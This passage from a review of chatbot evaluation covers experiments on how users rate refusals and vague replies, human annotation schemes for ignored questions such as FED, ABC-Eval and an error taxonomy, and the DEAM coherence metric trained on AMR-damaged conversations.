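In the concert chat, a friend would probably prefer "Why, are you thinking of getting tickets?" to "I'd rather not talk about last night, sorry", even though only the refusal settles the question. Likeability ratings could therefore favour the reply that leaves the question open. But the stakes in the chat are much lower, and a friend has less reason than a seller to look for a hidden motive.

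### Experiments with chatbots

The most direct way to test the effect of a missing answer is to control whether a chatbot answers a question and then ask people what they think. Few experiments do this, and those that do have mostly studied refusals.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, showed 480 people eight exchanges each. In each exchange, participants received a question, such as how vaccines work, and a harmless or harmful reason for asking it, then read a prepared reply. The reply answered in full, refused outright, refused with reasons, refused and offered information on a safer topic, or was deliberately vague. The vague replies sounded cooperative and never mentioned refusing, but gave only general information. The table shows how each type compared with a full answer on scales from 1 to 7.

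| Reply | How far it seemed to comply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −4.18 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with reasons | −3.39 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −3.13 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Vague reply | −1.34 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

The vague reply is the closest of these to the politician's dodge, and it did the least harm. People thought it mostly did what they had asked, and found it about as transparent as a refusal with reasons, although it was meant to withhold information without saying so. It also told them more than the refusals did, so their higher satisfaction could come from the information they received as well as from failing to notice what was missing.

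*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals with wrong answers. Each of 599 people read a chatbot's replies to 18 general-knowledge questions and rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. The chatbot refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group, and answered half of the remaining questions correctly and half falsely. People were most satisfied with correct answers, but they preferred false answers to refusals, even though they could tell, on average, that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones.

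Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2. Adding a short reason, such as that the chatbot had found conflicting information, raised the score to 1.91 when refusals were rare. When refusals were more frequent, adding a reason raised the score to only 1.41, which could have been due to chance.

Yet people's overall opinion of the chatbot was about the same in every group. Their average satisfaction across all 18 replies was 3.38 with no refusals and 3.21 with two explained refusals. Two scores of 1.91 among the 18 would lower the average by about 0.16, which is nearly all of the difference. So the refusals don't seem to have lowered people's opinion of the other replies.

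A single dialogue-level rating can miss unanswered questions, because people can dislike a missing answer and still give the chatbot the same overall mark. But the 18 questions in this study were unrelated, and the participants hadn't chosen them. A missing answer may matter more in a real conversation, where the next turn depends on it. Refusals also replaced both correct and false answers, so a chatbot that refused more often gave fewer of each.

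Both studies measured satisfaction, but neither measured coherence. The closest result comes from an earlier experiment by Wester and colleagues. According to Nahar and colleagues, brief refusals without a reason seemed less relevant in that experiment than more informative ones. There is also evidence that coherence affects what people think of a speaker. In *I like you better when you are coherent*, listeners trusted people more if they told personal memories coherently, and were more willing to interact with them. However, that study looked at stories rather than answers to questions.

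No published experiment seems to have varied only whether a partner answers a question and then asked people to rate the conversation's coherence. It is plausible that unanswered questions make a conversation seem less coherent, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers could test this by showing people the same chat with one answer either left in or replaced by an equally long and fluent remark on the same topic. They would need to collect the ratings before asking whether anyone had noticed a missing answer, because asking first would prompt people to look for one.

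## How human raters record engagement and ignored questions

To find out whether a chatbot ignores people's questions, a developer can have raters judge each conversation as a whole, name the fault in each bad reply, or mark particular behaviours in every reply. Judging whole conversations is by far the quickest. But people often overlook a missing answer when they aren't checking for one, as they did in the debate and mixed-up chat experiments, and raters asked for a general rating have no reason to check.

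### Rating the whole conversation

Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, collected ratings of this kind to test automatic scores against human judgment. Their FED dataset (for "fine-grained evaluation of dialog") covers 124 typed conversations. In 40, a person talked to Google's chatbot Meena, in 44 to an older chatbot called Mitsuku, and in 40 to another person who took the chatbot's place. Five crowdworkers read each conversation without knowing which system was involved. They first judged three replies, then rated the whole conversation on ten qualities and gave it an overall mark from 1 to 5.

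The ten qualities include coherence, which the instructions pair with "a good conversation flow", and inquisitiveness. For most of the qualities, the workers chose "no", "somewhat" or "yes", which appear in the table as 1, 2 and 3.

| Quality | Mitsuku | Meena | Human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent (1–3) | 2.20 | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Understands the user (1–3) | 2.23 | 2.86 | 2.98 |
| Inquisitive (1–3) | 2.35 | 2.76 | 2.88 |
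| Overall, whole conversation (1–5) | 3.10 | 4.11 | 4.60 |
| Overall, single replies (1–5) | 3.81 | 4.19 | 3.85 |

Raters scored Meena's individual replies higher than the human partners' replies, but preferred the human conversations overall. Mehri and Eskenazi point out that a reply that looks weaker by itself can lead to a better conversation. For example, "Really? When?" is dull by itself, but it may prompt the other person to tell a good story. Averaging the scores for individual replies is therefore a poor substitute for asking raters about the whole conversation.

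None of the ten qualities concerns unanswered questions. A worker who noticed one might have lowered the score for coherence, understanding or the overall conversation, or might have left the scores unchanged. Meena and the human partners also both scored close to the maximum for coherence, which left little room for small differences to show.

Mehri and Eskenazi removed outliers before measuring how well the workers agreed. They dropped the label furthest from the average of the five if it was more than half a standard deviation away. If the workers disagree at all, the furthest label is at least 0.89 standard deviations from the average, so the rule always removes a label. For example, if four say "yes" and one says "no", the "no" is dropped and the group becomes unanimous. After this step, the Spearman correlation between one worker's answers and the average of the others was 0.81 for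 coherence and 0.77 for inquisitiveness. The workers therefore appear to have agreed very well, but these correlations can't be compared with the kappas in other studies.

Mehri and Eskenazi also estimated how much each quality contributed to the overall mark. Coherence got 11% and inquisitiveness 9.5%, where ten equally important qualities would get 10% each. Their formula gives a positive share even to a quality with no effect, so these shares don't establish that both qualities matter.

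### Replacing the scale with yes/no questions

Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, found that asking annotators four yes/no questions about each reply was much faster than asking them to rate coherence and engagement directly. They had more than 15,000 conversations to annotate, all from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built chatbots for Amazon's voice assistant. Annotators saw the conversation up to the reply they were judging.

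| Statement about the reply | Stands in for | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| It is comprehensible | Coherence | 80% |
| It is on topic | Coherence | 45% |
| It is interesting | Engagement | 16% |
| I want to continue the conversation | Engagement | 71% |

The two measures of engagement gave very different results. Annotators wanted to continue the conversation after 71% of replies but found only 16% interesting, so at least 55% made them want to continue without being interesting. The instructions help explain this, because they gave a question about the current subject as an example of a reason to continue. A bot could therefore be rated as engaging for asking a question, even if the rest of its reply was dull. At least 35% of replies were comprehensible but off topic. Merging comprehensibility and relevance into one coherence score, and interest and wanting to continue into one engagement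 score, therefore loses a good deal of information.

A reply can also count towards coherence without answering the user's question. To illustrate "on topic", Yi and colleagues describe a user who asks about a baseball player on the LA Dodgers and a chatbot that mentions something about the team. Under the instructions, annotators accept such a reply even if it contains nothing about the player.

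Yi and colleagues later returned to rating scales to compare versions of their own chatbot. Four annotators rated 250 exchanges from 1 to 5 for coherence and engagement. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42, which the team attributes partly to the subjectivity of the task.

### Naming what went wrong

Error labels are meant to help developers find the cause of a low mark, provided that raters can agree on what the error was. *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems* (Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues, 2021) merges two earlier lists of errors. The first was based on theory and treated each error as a breach of one of Grice's maxims. For the second, researchers wrote more than 1,500 comments on faulty replies and used a program to sort the comments into 17 clusters, one of which became "ignore user question".

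The merged list has 17 types of fault, arranged by how much of the conversation one must look at to see them and by whether the reply breaks the expected form or only has the wrong content.

| What the rater looks at | Wrong form | Wrong content |
|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | Uninterpretable; grammatical error | Semantic error; wrong information |
| The reply and the turn before it | Ignore question; ignore request; ignore proposal; ignore greeting | Ignore expectation |
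| The conversation so far | Unclear intention; topic transition error; lack of information | Self-contradiction; contradiction; repetition |
| Society at large | Lack of sociality | Lack of common sense |

"Ignore question" means that the reply fails to complete an adjacency pair. The rater checks whether the reply contains the type of answer the question calls for, such as a yes or no, a person or a place. A bot fails this check if it is asked what it eats and replies "I like sports", or if it is asked which prefecture Yokosuka is in and replies that it is moving there from Yokohama. "Ignore expectation" covers a reply that has the right form but is unhelpful, as when a user asks "Do you have favorite sweets?" and the bot says only "Yes."

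Taken literally, the definition of "ignore question" also covers the open refusal in the concert chat, because "I'd rather not talk about last night, sorry" contains neither an opinion nor a yes or no. But Higashinaka and colleagues would probably have left out most polite refusals, because they labelled only replies that at least 15 of 30 people had already judged to cause, or possibly cause, a breakdown in the conversation.

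#### Whether raters agree on the error

Two experts and ten crowdworkers labelled 599 such replies, taken from 80 Japanese conversations with three chatbots. Raters could give a reply more than one label, so the team used a version of Fleiss's kappa that allows partial agreement. For example, if one rater chooses only "ignore question" and another chooses both "ignore question" and "unclear intention", the second rater's labels each get a weight of one half. The overlap is then 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the average of the two raters' summed squared weights is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Dividing the overlap by this average gives an agreement of 0.67 for that reply, before the correction for chance.

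| List of errors | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on Grice's maxims | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Based on researchers' comments | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Merged | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The label "ignore question" accounted for some of the improvement. Raters using the list based on Grice had split many of the replies that ignored a question between "non-understanding" and "unclear intention", but with the merged list they reliably chose "ignore question". They still often added "unclear intention", which is understandable because someone whose question goes unanswered is left wondering why the bot said what it did.

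#### How often the error was an ignored question

For the three chatbots in the main test, ignored questions made up 18% to 24% of errors. Higashinaka and colleagues also looked at two newer chatbots based on neural networks, for which the figures were only 1.4% and 3.6%. One of these was a Japanese version of Facebook's BlenderBot, and most of its errors were wrong information or self-contradictions.

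These percentages are shares of the faulty replies, not of all replies. If a bot ignores five questions in every hundred replies and its other errors rise from 15 to 45, the share for ignored questions falls from 25% to 10%, even though the bot ignores users as often as before. The newer figures are also uncertain because they come from only two experts and ten conversations per bot, but they fit the idea that later chatbots fail less by missing the question than by answering it wrongly.

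### ABC-Eval: checking every reply for set behaviours

Raters have to check good replies as well as bad ones to measure how often a chatbot ignores its users. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) presents a method for this called ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation). For every reply in a conversation, a rater answers yes or no to whether it shows a given behaviour. The method covers 16 behaviours and scores each by the percentage of replies that show it.

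The team tried the method on four chatbots: Blender2, Blender-Decode, BART-FiD-RAG and Emora. They had started with six in October 2021 but dropped two that couldn't sustain a conversation. One of those two, which had been trained to give empathetic replies, answered a user's question about its job with "I am sure you will do great!" For the full study, 46 undergraduates held 400 conversations, 100 with each bot, on any subject they liked. Each conversation ran to at least 30 messages, about 15 of them from the bot. The students rated each of their own conversations from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and after every second conversation they compared the last two.

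Four of the 16 labels concern how a reply relates to what came before.

| Label | Definition |
|---|---|
| Ignore | "The response ignores what the user just said." |
| Irrelevant | The response "interrupts the current topic of discussion by presenting unrelated information." |
| Follow-up | The bot "explores, elaborates on, or asks about" something the user has just said. |
| Topic switch | "The response introduces a new topic of conversation." |

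Two of these labels are broader than their names suggest. A bot can earn "Follow-up" without asking anything, by adding a thought of its own to the user's remark. "Ignore" applies when the bot passes over any remark, whether or not it was a question. In the concert chat, the remark about the bike would count as Ignore and the open refusal would not, which is an advantage over the check for a matching answer type. The half answer about the band and the hot hall is harder to label. It plainly responds to the user, so many raters would leave Ignore unticked even though it never answers "Would you go again?"

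#### Training the raters

In their first trial, Finch and colleagues gave raters three tasks with four to nine labels each, and agreement was only 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure much like kappa. The raters complained that they couldn't keep so many labels in mind. The team then settled on splitting the work into eight tasks of one to four labels. Among raters with a graduate-level education, who took part in both trials, agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.50.

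They also wrote three practice conversations for each task, full of borderline cases that earlier raters had got wrong. After each one, raters saw their mistakes with an explanation. The third was a test. For most tasks, including the one with Ignore and Follow-up, raters could continue only if they made mistakes on fewer than three replies. In a small trial, dropping the people who failed raised agreement only from 0.43 to 0.45, so the training may help more by teaching raters than by excluding some of them.

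The need for careful raters limited who could do the job. Finch and colleagues offered five conversations to students, Mechanical Turk workers and workers from the annotation company SurgeHQ. After two weeks, only the SurgeHQ workers had finished. Too few students took part, and too few Mechanical Turk workers passed the training. But SurgeHQ workers earned about $20 an hour, twice as much as the others, so the comparison doesn't prove the other groups were incapable.

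#### How often the bots ignored people

Raters judged that about 10% of replies ignored the user and 10% to 20% were irrelevant, depending on the bot. If the replies that ignored the user were spread at random, about four in five 15-reply conversations would contain at least one. A conversation could contain such replies and still get a respectable overall rating. All four bots date from 2021 or earlier and were far weaker than today's, so the 10% figure is not a sound estimate for a current model.

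### How far raters agree about an ignored remark

Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) later studied the same conversations in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*. To get a human benchmark for automatic labeling, they compared the labels that two people had separately given to 1,634 replies. The two people agreed on 92.0% of replies for Ignore and 85.4% for Irrelevant.

The 92% agreement is high largely because Ignores were rare. Each set contained about 170 of them, so a rater who never ticked the box would still have matched the other on about 90% of replies. Corrected for chance, agreement is roughly 0.57 for Ignore and 0.46 for Irrelevant. About 235 replies got an Ignore from at least one rater, but only about 105 got it from both. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, lists this kind of label imbalance among the factors researchers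 have to take into account.

Raters agreed less when they rated whole conversations. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) had different groups rate the ABC-Eval conversations from 1 to 5. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for two members of the same group.

| Rating of the whole conversation | SurgeHQ workers | Students who only read the chats | Chatbot developers |
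|---|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Overall quality | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The SurgeHQ column is the fairest comparison, because people from the same company applied the Ignore label. They agreed with each other much more on whether a reply ignored the user than on how relevant a bot had been over a whole conversation. Some of that difference may come from the training that accompanied the yes/no labels. The developers' high figures come from only three people and 25 conversations.

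Outside raters from SurgeHQ also agreed little with the students who had done the chatting, with an alpha of 0.24 for engagingness and 0.28 for relevance. This is another sign that readers and participants judge a conversation differently, but the SurgeHQ workers agreed little better with one another, so the ratings may just be noisy.

Noise of this sort matters less for comparing chatbots than for judging one conversation, because errors partly cancel out over a hundred conversations. In the study, the groups of raters usually saw differences of similar size between the bots, but developers tended to see larger differences than anyone else. The researchers advise against using developers as raters to learn what ordinary users think.

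Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Common Law Annotations* that good agreement between raters doesn't guarantee that their labels are valid or that another team could reproduce them. For example, raters trained to tick Ignore for every refusal would agree closely, but the resulting score wouldn't distinguish rude bots from candid ones.

### Which labels matter to users

To find out which behaviours mattered, Finch and colleagues tested how well the rate of each label in a conversation predicted the overall quality reported by the student who took part. Other people assigned the labels, so a single rater's mood couldn't influence both numbers.

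The Ignore and Irrelevant labels were substantially related to quality, as were the labels for empathy, contradiction and repetition. Errors of common sense were among the strongest predictors. Ignore also added information that the other labels didn't provide, so it recorded more than whether a bot was generally bad. In each of these areas, the yes/no labels tended to predict quality better than the corresponding 1-to-5 ratings.

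Follow-up was not among the labels that stood out, although people in the chat experiments liked partners who asked more questions. One possible reason is that the label counts elaborations as well as questions. Frequent follow-ups may also do little for a bot that contradicts itself. The result is a correlation across four bots, so it doesn't show that users are indifferent to follow-up questions.

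A measure should also distinguish between chatbots. The team compared four bots, using 32 conversations per bot, and counted how many of the six possible pairs differed significantly on each measure at the usual 5% level.

| Pairs separated | Yes/no labels on each reply | 1-to-5 ratings of the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Fact contradiction | None |
| 5 | Follow-up, topic switch, fact usage, lack of empathy, self-contradiction | None |
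| 4 | Preference information | None |
| 3 | Empathetic, redundant, uninterpretable | Emotional understanding, grammaticality, proactivity |
| 2 | Ignore, irrelevant, common-sense contradiction, life information | Engagingness, relevance, consistency, informativeness |
| 1 | Partner contradiction | Overall quality |
| 0 | Antisocial | None |

Follow-up and Ignore are useful for different purposes. The bots clearly varied in how often they followed up on what users said, but this was a difference of style more than of quality. Ignoring the user was associated with lower quality, but the Ignore label distinguished only two pairs of bots, no more than the whole-conversation rating for relevance did. This may be because all four bots ignored users at similar rates.

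The yes/no labels had an advantage in this comparison because each conversation supplied about 15 labelled replies but only one overall rating. Replies from the same conversation tend to resemble one another, so if the tests treated them as independent, some of the pairs may have been less distinct than they appeared.

### One chat scored in each way

In a hypothetical chat, the bot replies 15 times. Six replies follow up on what the user has said, four of them with a question. Two others ignore a question from the user. When the user asks whether the bot would go to another concert, it talks about bikes, and when the user asks what time the concert finished, it talks about the band. The other seven replies are ordinary. The table shows how careful raters might record this.

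| Method | Ignored questions | Follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 3 out of 5, with no reason given | Part of the same 3 |
| FED's whole-conversation qualities | Coherent: "somewhat" | Inquisitive: "yes" |
| Yi and colleagues' yes/no questions | On topic: 14 of 15 replies | Want to continue: "yes" for the six follow-ups and probably some others |
| Higashinaka and colleagues' error labels | "Ignore question" twice, or once if readers let the reply about the band pass | Not recorded |
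| ABC-Eval | Ignore: 2 of 15, or 13%; Irrelevant: 1 of 15, or 7% | Follow-up: 6 of 15, or 40% |

The rater who gave a 3 might have started from 3, taken off a point for the two missing answers and added one for the bot's interest in the user. A bot that answered everything but never followed up on anything would also get a 3. If the developer fixed the missing answers but made the bot less curious, the rating would stay at 3, and the developer might conclude that the change had done nothing.

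ABC-Eval records ignored questions separately from engagement, but its 13% figure is a share of the bot's replies, not of the user's questions. A bot that ignores two questions over the same number of replies therefore gets the same score whether the user asked two questions or ten. The label also stays in place if the bot answers two turns later, so it doesn't show whether a question was still unresolved at the end of the conversation.

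The score is also unreliable for a single chat. In the double-labelled replies, when one rater chose Ignore, the other did so about 62% of the time. If that rate held here, a second rater would have only about a 38% chance of marking both questions as ignored.

### What each method costs

The table gives the median time Finch and colleagues recorded for rating one conversation, and the cost at $20 an hour. The shorter version of ABC-Eval keeps only the labels that did best in their tests.

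| Method | Minutes per conversation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eight ratings of the whole conversation | 2.8 | $0.94 |
| ABC-Eval, shorter version | 15.2 | $5.06 |
| Eight ratings of every reply | 19.9 | $6.65 |
| ABC-Eval, all 16 labels | 25.6 | $8.53 |

Rating every reply from 1 to 5 is hard to justify on these figures, because it took longer than the shorter ABC-Eval and mostly produced less reliable judgments. A team interested only in ignored questions and follow-ups can save money by running just the ABC-Eval task that covers Ignore, Irrelevant, Follow-up and Topic switch. Finch and colleagues paid $1.87 per conversation for that task, which is about five and a half minutes' work at their hourly rate.

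The method that takes raters the least time per conversation may not be the fastest way to detect an improvement. Suppose a new version of a bot ignores users in 5% of its replies instead of 10%, which means 0.75 fewer ignored remarks in a 15-reply chat. If raters notice one ignored remark in five and take off a point each time, the average rating rises by only 0.15. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, a test would need about 700 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. If raters instead labelled whether each reply ignored the user, detecting the drop from 10% to 5% would take about 430 replies per version, or some 29 conversations, and somewhat more if ignored remarks cluster in a few bad chats. The labelling would take around three hours per version, compared with more than 30 hours for the ratings.

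The result depends almost entirely on how much raters notice. If they caught every ignored remark, about 28 conversations would be enough to detect the change from the overall rating, and the labels would be a waste of money. The labels are worth paying for when the fault is easy to miss, as when a fluent, on-topic reply ignores a remark.

A whole-conversation rating is enough to find out which of two chatbots people prefer, and Finch and colleagues recommend it for overall quality. Error labels are more useful at an earlier stage, when a developer has many failed conversations but doesn't yet know what is wrong with them. Labeling can take more work than it appears to, since Higashinaka and colleagues relied on 30 people per reply to decide which replies had failed. Once the developer has a particular fault in mind, it makes sense to have users rate their conversations overall and trained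 raters label a sample of them for that fault.

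## Training a coherence score on conversations with questions removed

Labelling every reply by hand costs several dollars a conversation, so developers would like a program to judge conversations instead. They can train one to tell good conversations from bad ones by giving it many examples of each. Researchers have large collections of good conversations between people but few labelled bad ones, so they usually make bad ones, called negative examples, by damaging good ones.

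Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues (2022) argued in *DEAM* that a conversation loses coherence when a speaker evades questions or stops giving detail. They therefore deleted questions and details from human chats, which earlier teams had not done, and trained a program to tell the damaged chats from good ones. Its scores matched human ratings better than earlier programs' scores did, but it may not have learned to notice unanswered questions.

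### Damage by shuffling

Older methods moved whole turns around. *Coherence Models for Dialogue* (2018) tested whether a program could rank a conversation above 20 copies with the turns in random order. *Measuring Semantic Coherence of a Conversation* (2018), by Svitlana Vakulenko and colleagues, tested whether a program could tell real conversations from artificially generated ones. *Dialogue Coherence Assessment Without Explicit Dialogue Act Labels* (2019), by Mohsen Mesgar and colleagues, introduced two subtler kinds of damage, replacing a turn with one from another conversation and shuffling only one speaker's turns. *DynaEval* (2021) trained a program on both.

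These methods produce questions without answers. If a program shuffles only the partner's turns in the concert chat, the user's "How was the concert?" will probably get a reply meant for another question. But the mismatch is usually obvious. Ghazarian and colleagues objected that advanced chatbots rarely go completely off topic, so learning to spot such mismatches teaches a program little about the mistakes chatbots make. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) used shuffling only as a broad baseline for finer tests.

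### Sentences as graphs

Ghazarian and colleagues made subtler changes by editing the meaning of sentences instead of their order. They used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that shows the meaning of a sentence as a graph. The points are concepts, such as "watch" or "you", and labelled links mark how the concepts relate, such as who is watching and what they watch. AMR leaves out grammatical details such as tense.

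AMR marks the information missing from a question with a node named "amr-unknown". *Question-parsing with Abstract Meaning Representation enhanced by adding small datasets* (Heinecke, Boritchev and Herledan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which city hosted the 2010 Winter Olympics. Its graph is almost the same as the graph of the answer, with "amr-unknown" in place of Vancouver's name. In a yes/no question, the marker goes where the graph would record whether the statement is true. A program can therefore find questions without relying on question marks.

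DEAM uses these graphs in four steps:

1. A language model called T5, trained for the purpose, converts each human conversation into graphs.
2. A program damages some of the graphs.
3. A second T5 model turns the damaged graphs back into sentences, adjusting the grammar so that they read fairly smoothly.
4. RoBERTa, a language model built for analysing text, learns to tell coherent conversations from damaged ones.

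The trained RoBERTa estimates the probability, between 0 and 1, that a new conversation belongs to the coherent group. This probability is the coherence score. The training requires no human ratings. Ghazarian and colleagues used about 35,000 conversations, half of them damaged. The originals came from PersonaChat and from TopicalChat, where people discuss material they have been given to read.

### The four kinds of damage

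Ghazarian and colleagues illustrate the damage with a chat about the children's programme *Sesame Street* and one of its characters, Oscar the Grouch.

| Damage | Change to the graph | Result in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Copies a part, reverses its meaning and inserts it elsewhere | Someone who liked Oscar later hates him |
| Inconsistent reference | Swaps a pronoun for another pronoun or a noun from the chat | "He" becomes "they", although the subject is still Oscar |
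| Irrelevancy | Swaps a concept for one from another turn | A question about watching the programme becomes one about listening to it |
| Decreased engagement | Deletes a question or some detail | A question about Oscar's colour disappears |

In the last case, a speaker says that Oscar is one of their favourite characters too, asks why he is green, and adds that they have always wondered. A simplified graph of the turn looks like this:

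```
whole turn
├─ sentence 1: he is one of my favourite characters
├─ sentence 2: green
│    ├─ who: he
│    └─ cause: amr-unknown
└─ sentence 3: wonder
     ├─ who: I
     ├─ about: that
     └─ when: always
```

The program finds "amr-unknown" and deletes the whole branch for sentence 2. The second T5 model then generates a turn that ends "I always wonder that", with nothing for "that" to refer to. The other speaker's next remark, that Oscar used to be orange, now seems unprompted.

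Deleting a question is only one of three ways in which DEAM decreases engagement. The examples in this table are invented.

| What the program deletes | How it chooses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question | Looks for "amr-unknown" in a turn with several sentences | "I saw them once. How was the concert?" | "I saw them once." |
| The most detailed utterance | Looks for the graph with the most levels | "The hall was hot because the fan they had just repaired broke again. I left early." | "I left early." |
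| Fine detail | Picks lower branches at random | "We watched the band from the balcony." | "We watched." |

The number of levels in a graph is a crude measure of detail. "My sister said her friend thought the band was good" has several levels because its clauses are nested. "Loud, but I'd go again" has fewer, although the user learns more from it about what the speaker thought.

### How well the score matches people's ratings

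Ghazarian and colleagues compared DEAM's scores with human ratings on the FED dataset, which has 125 conversations by their count, and on DSTC9, which has 2,200 conversations between people and chatbots from a 2020 competition. In the fairest comparison, they kept the human conversations and the RoBERTa classifier the same and changed only how they damaged the conversations. The table gives Spearman correlations.

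| Method of damage | FED: coherence | FED: overall quality | DSTC9: coherence | DSTC9: overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesgar and colleagues' | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Vakulenko and colleagues', adapted | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| *DynaEval*'s | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| DEAM's | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

DEAM's damage gave the best results throughout, although the gain on DSTC9 was small. If the ratings and scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.47 means that the program would be right about 66% of the time when picking which of two conversations people found more coherent. With a correlation of 0.19, it would be right about 56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

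On FED, DEAM's scores matched people's ratings of overall quality better than their ratings of coherence, which it was meant to measure. This can happen because people's ratings of different qualities tend to rise and fall together, but it suggests that DEAM learned something broader than coherence, or something else that people like.

Ghazarian and colleagues also retrained the older systems with those systems' own classifiers, which made DEAM's lead look much larger. The retrained *DynaEval* had a correlation of −0.36 with coherence on FED, so it tended to give higher scores to conversations people found less coherent. RoBERTa trained on the same kind of damage reached 0.32, so most of the difference between DEAM and the retrained *DynaEval* came from something other than DEAM's new way of damaging conversations. DEAM's advantage also depended on the training conversations. When both systems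 were trained on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, DEAM's correlation with coherence on FED was 0.18, against 0.17 for Vakulenko and colleagues' system.

### What happens without the engagement damage

The team ran an ablation to find out which damage mattered. In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system, retrain the rest and measure the change.

| Damage used in training | FED: coherence | FED: overall quality | DSTC9: coherence | DSTC9: overall quality |
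|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| No contradiction | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| No inconsistent reference | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| No irrelevancy | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| No decreased engagement | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

On FED, removing the engagement damage lowered the score most, though removing irrelevancy lowered it nearly as much. An ablation like this can show that training on a certain kind of damage helped the program, but not that people gave low ratings because a chatbot evaded their questions. It also can't show that deleting questions helped, because the team removed all three kinds of deletion together, and the whole gain may have come from deleting details.

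FED is also small. To estimate a confidence interval for a correlation r, one can convert it to a quantity z that behaves more like a bell curve:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.47, z is about 0.51. Its standard error is roughly 1/√(n − 3), or 0.09 for 125 conversations. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range of 0.33 to 0.69 for z, which converts back to a 95% interval of about 0.32 to 0.60 for the correlation.

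The 0.34 without engagement damage falls inside that interval, but the difference could still be real, since both versions scored the same 125 conversations and probably made some of the same mistakes. A standard test for such cases would find a clear difference only if the two versions' scores had a correlation of about 0.67 or more with each other, and the paper doesn't report that correlation. It also gives just one result per version, and training the same program twice can give somewhat different results. The engagement damage probably helped on FED, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

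DSTC9 has more conversations, so the interval around DEAM's correlation of 0.19 is much narrower, about 0.15 to 0.23. On this dataset, removing the engagement damage from training lowered the correlation with coherence by only 0.01 and the correlation with overall quality by slightly more. These results give almost no evidence that the engagement damage helped the program measure coherence.

### An answer without a question

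A more basic problem is that DEAM's method removes the wrong half of the pair. When a chatbot ignores a question, the question is still there and the answer is missing. Deleting a question from a human chat leaves an answer that nothing called for. Here is the difference in the concert chat:

| Version | User | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "I saw them once. How was the concert?" | "Loud and a bit too long." |
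| After DEAM deletes the question | "I saw them once." | "Loud and a bit too long." |
| After the partner ignores the question | "I saw them once. How was the concert?" | "I've been looking for a new bike all week." |

A program might learn from the second version that neighbouring turns should fit together, and then apply this to the third. But it could also learn that coherent conversations contain more questions. In that case, a chatbot could raise its score by asking more questions, whether or not it answered any.

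The *Sesame Street* example shows how much these lessons can differ. The reply that Oscar used to be orange doesn't explain why he is green, so Thomas and colleagues' annotators might have called it a deflection. DEAM still treats the original chat, where the question gets no direct answer, as coherent, and the damaged copy, where the question is missing, as incoherent.

DEAM deletes the most detailed utterance without checking whether it answers a question, so it may leave some questions unanswered. Ghazarian and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

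DEAM probably also misses some questions. Heinecke and colleagues found almost no real questions in the main collection of hand-drawn graphs that researchers use to train AMR programs. When they added 357 short questions to the training data, the accuracy of a T5 model's graphs for similar questions rose from 87.2 to 90.0 out of 100. Those were tidy quiz questions, but people in chats often leave out words or ask things in passing. If DEAM's first T5 model parses a question as a statement, the graph has no "amr-unknown" for DEAM to find.

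### Traces of the rewriting

Converting a sentence to a graph and back changes it even when nobody damages the graph. In Ghazarian and colleagues' examples, a statement about what a basketball player did becomes one about what he will do, and a surprised question about someone's part in a show becomes a statement that he has little part in it. If only the damaged chats went through this process, RoBERTa could learn to identify them by these changes and ignore coherence.

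The article seems to describe the coherent examples as the original human chats. But Ghazarian and colleagues say in the notes to their code that the coherent and incoherent training conversations "resulted from AMRs/Manipulated_AMRs". This suggests that they rewrote both groups, in which case a model couldn't tell the groups apart just by detecting which conversations had been rewritten. The wording is too brief to be sure.

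Even then, a damaged graph can produce a sentence that is odd by itself. In one of their examples, a remark that a bus is too crowded becomes "I am too crowded", which a program can flag without the rest of the conversation. A simple check would be to test the classifier on single turns. If it could still pick out most of the damaged chats, it wouldn't have needed to learn much about how turns fit together.

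*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) uses a stricter control. Its tests include nine kinds of damage, such as contradictions and changes of topic, and compare each damaged text with the most heavily rewritten harmless version of the same original. A score passes only if it penalises the damage more than the rewriting. For DEAM, the harmless version could be the same chat converted to graphs and back with nothing deleted.

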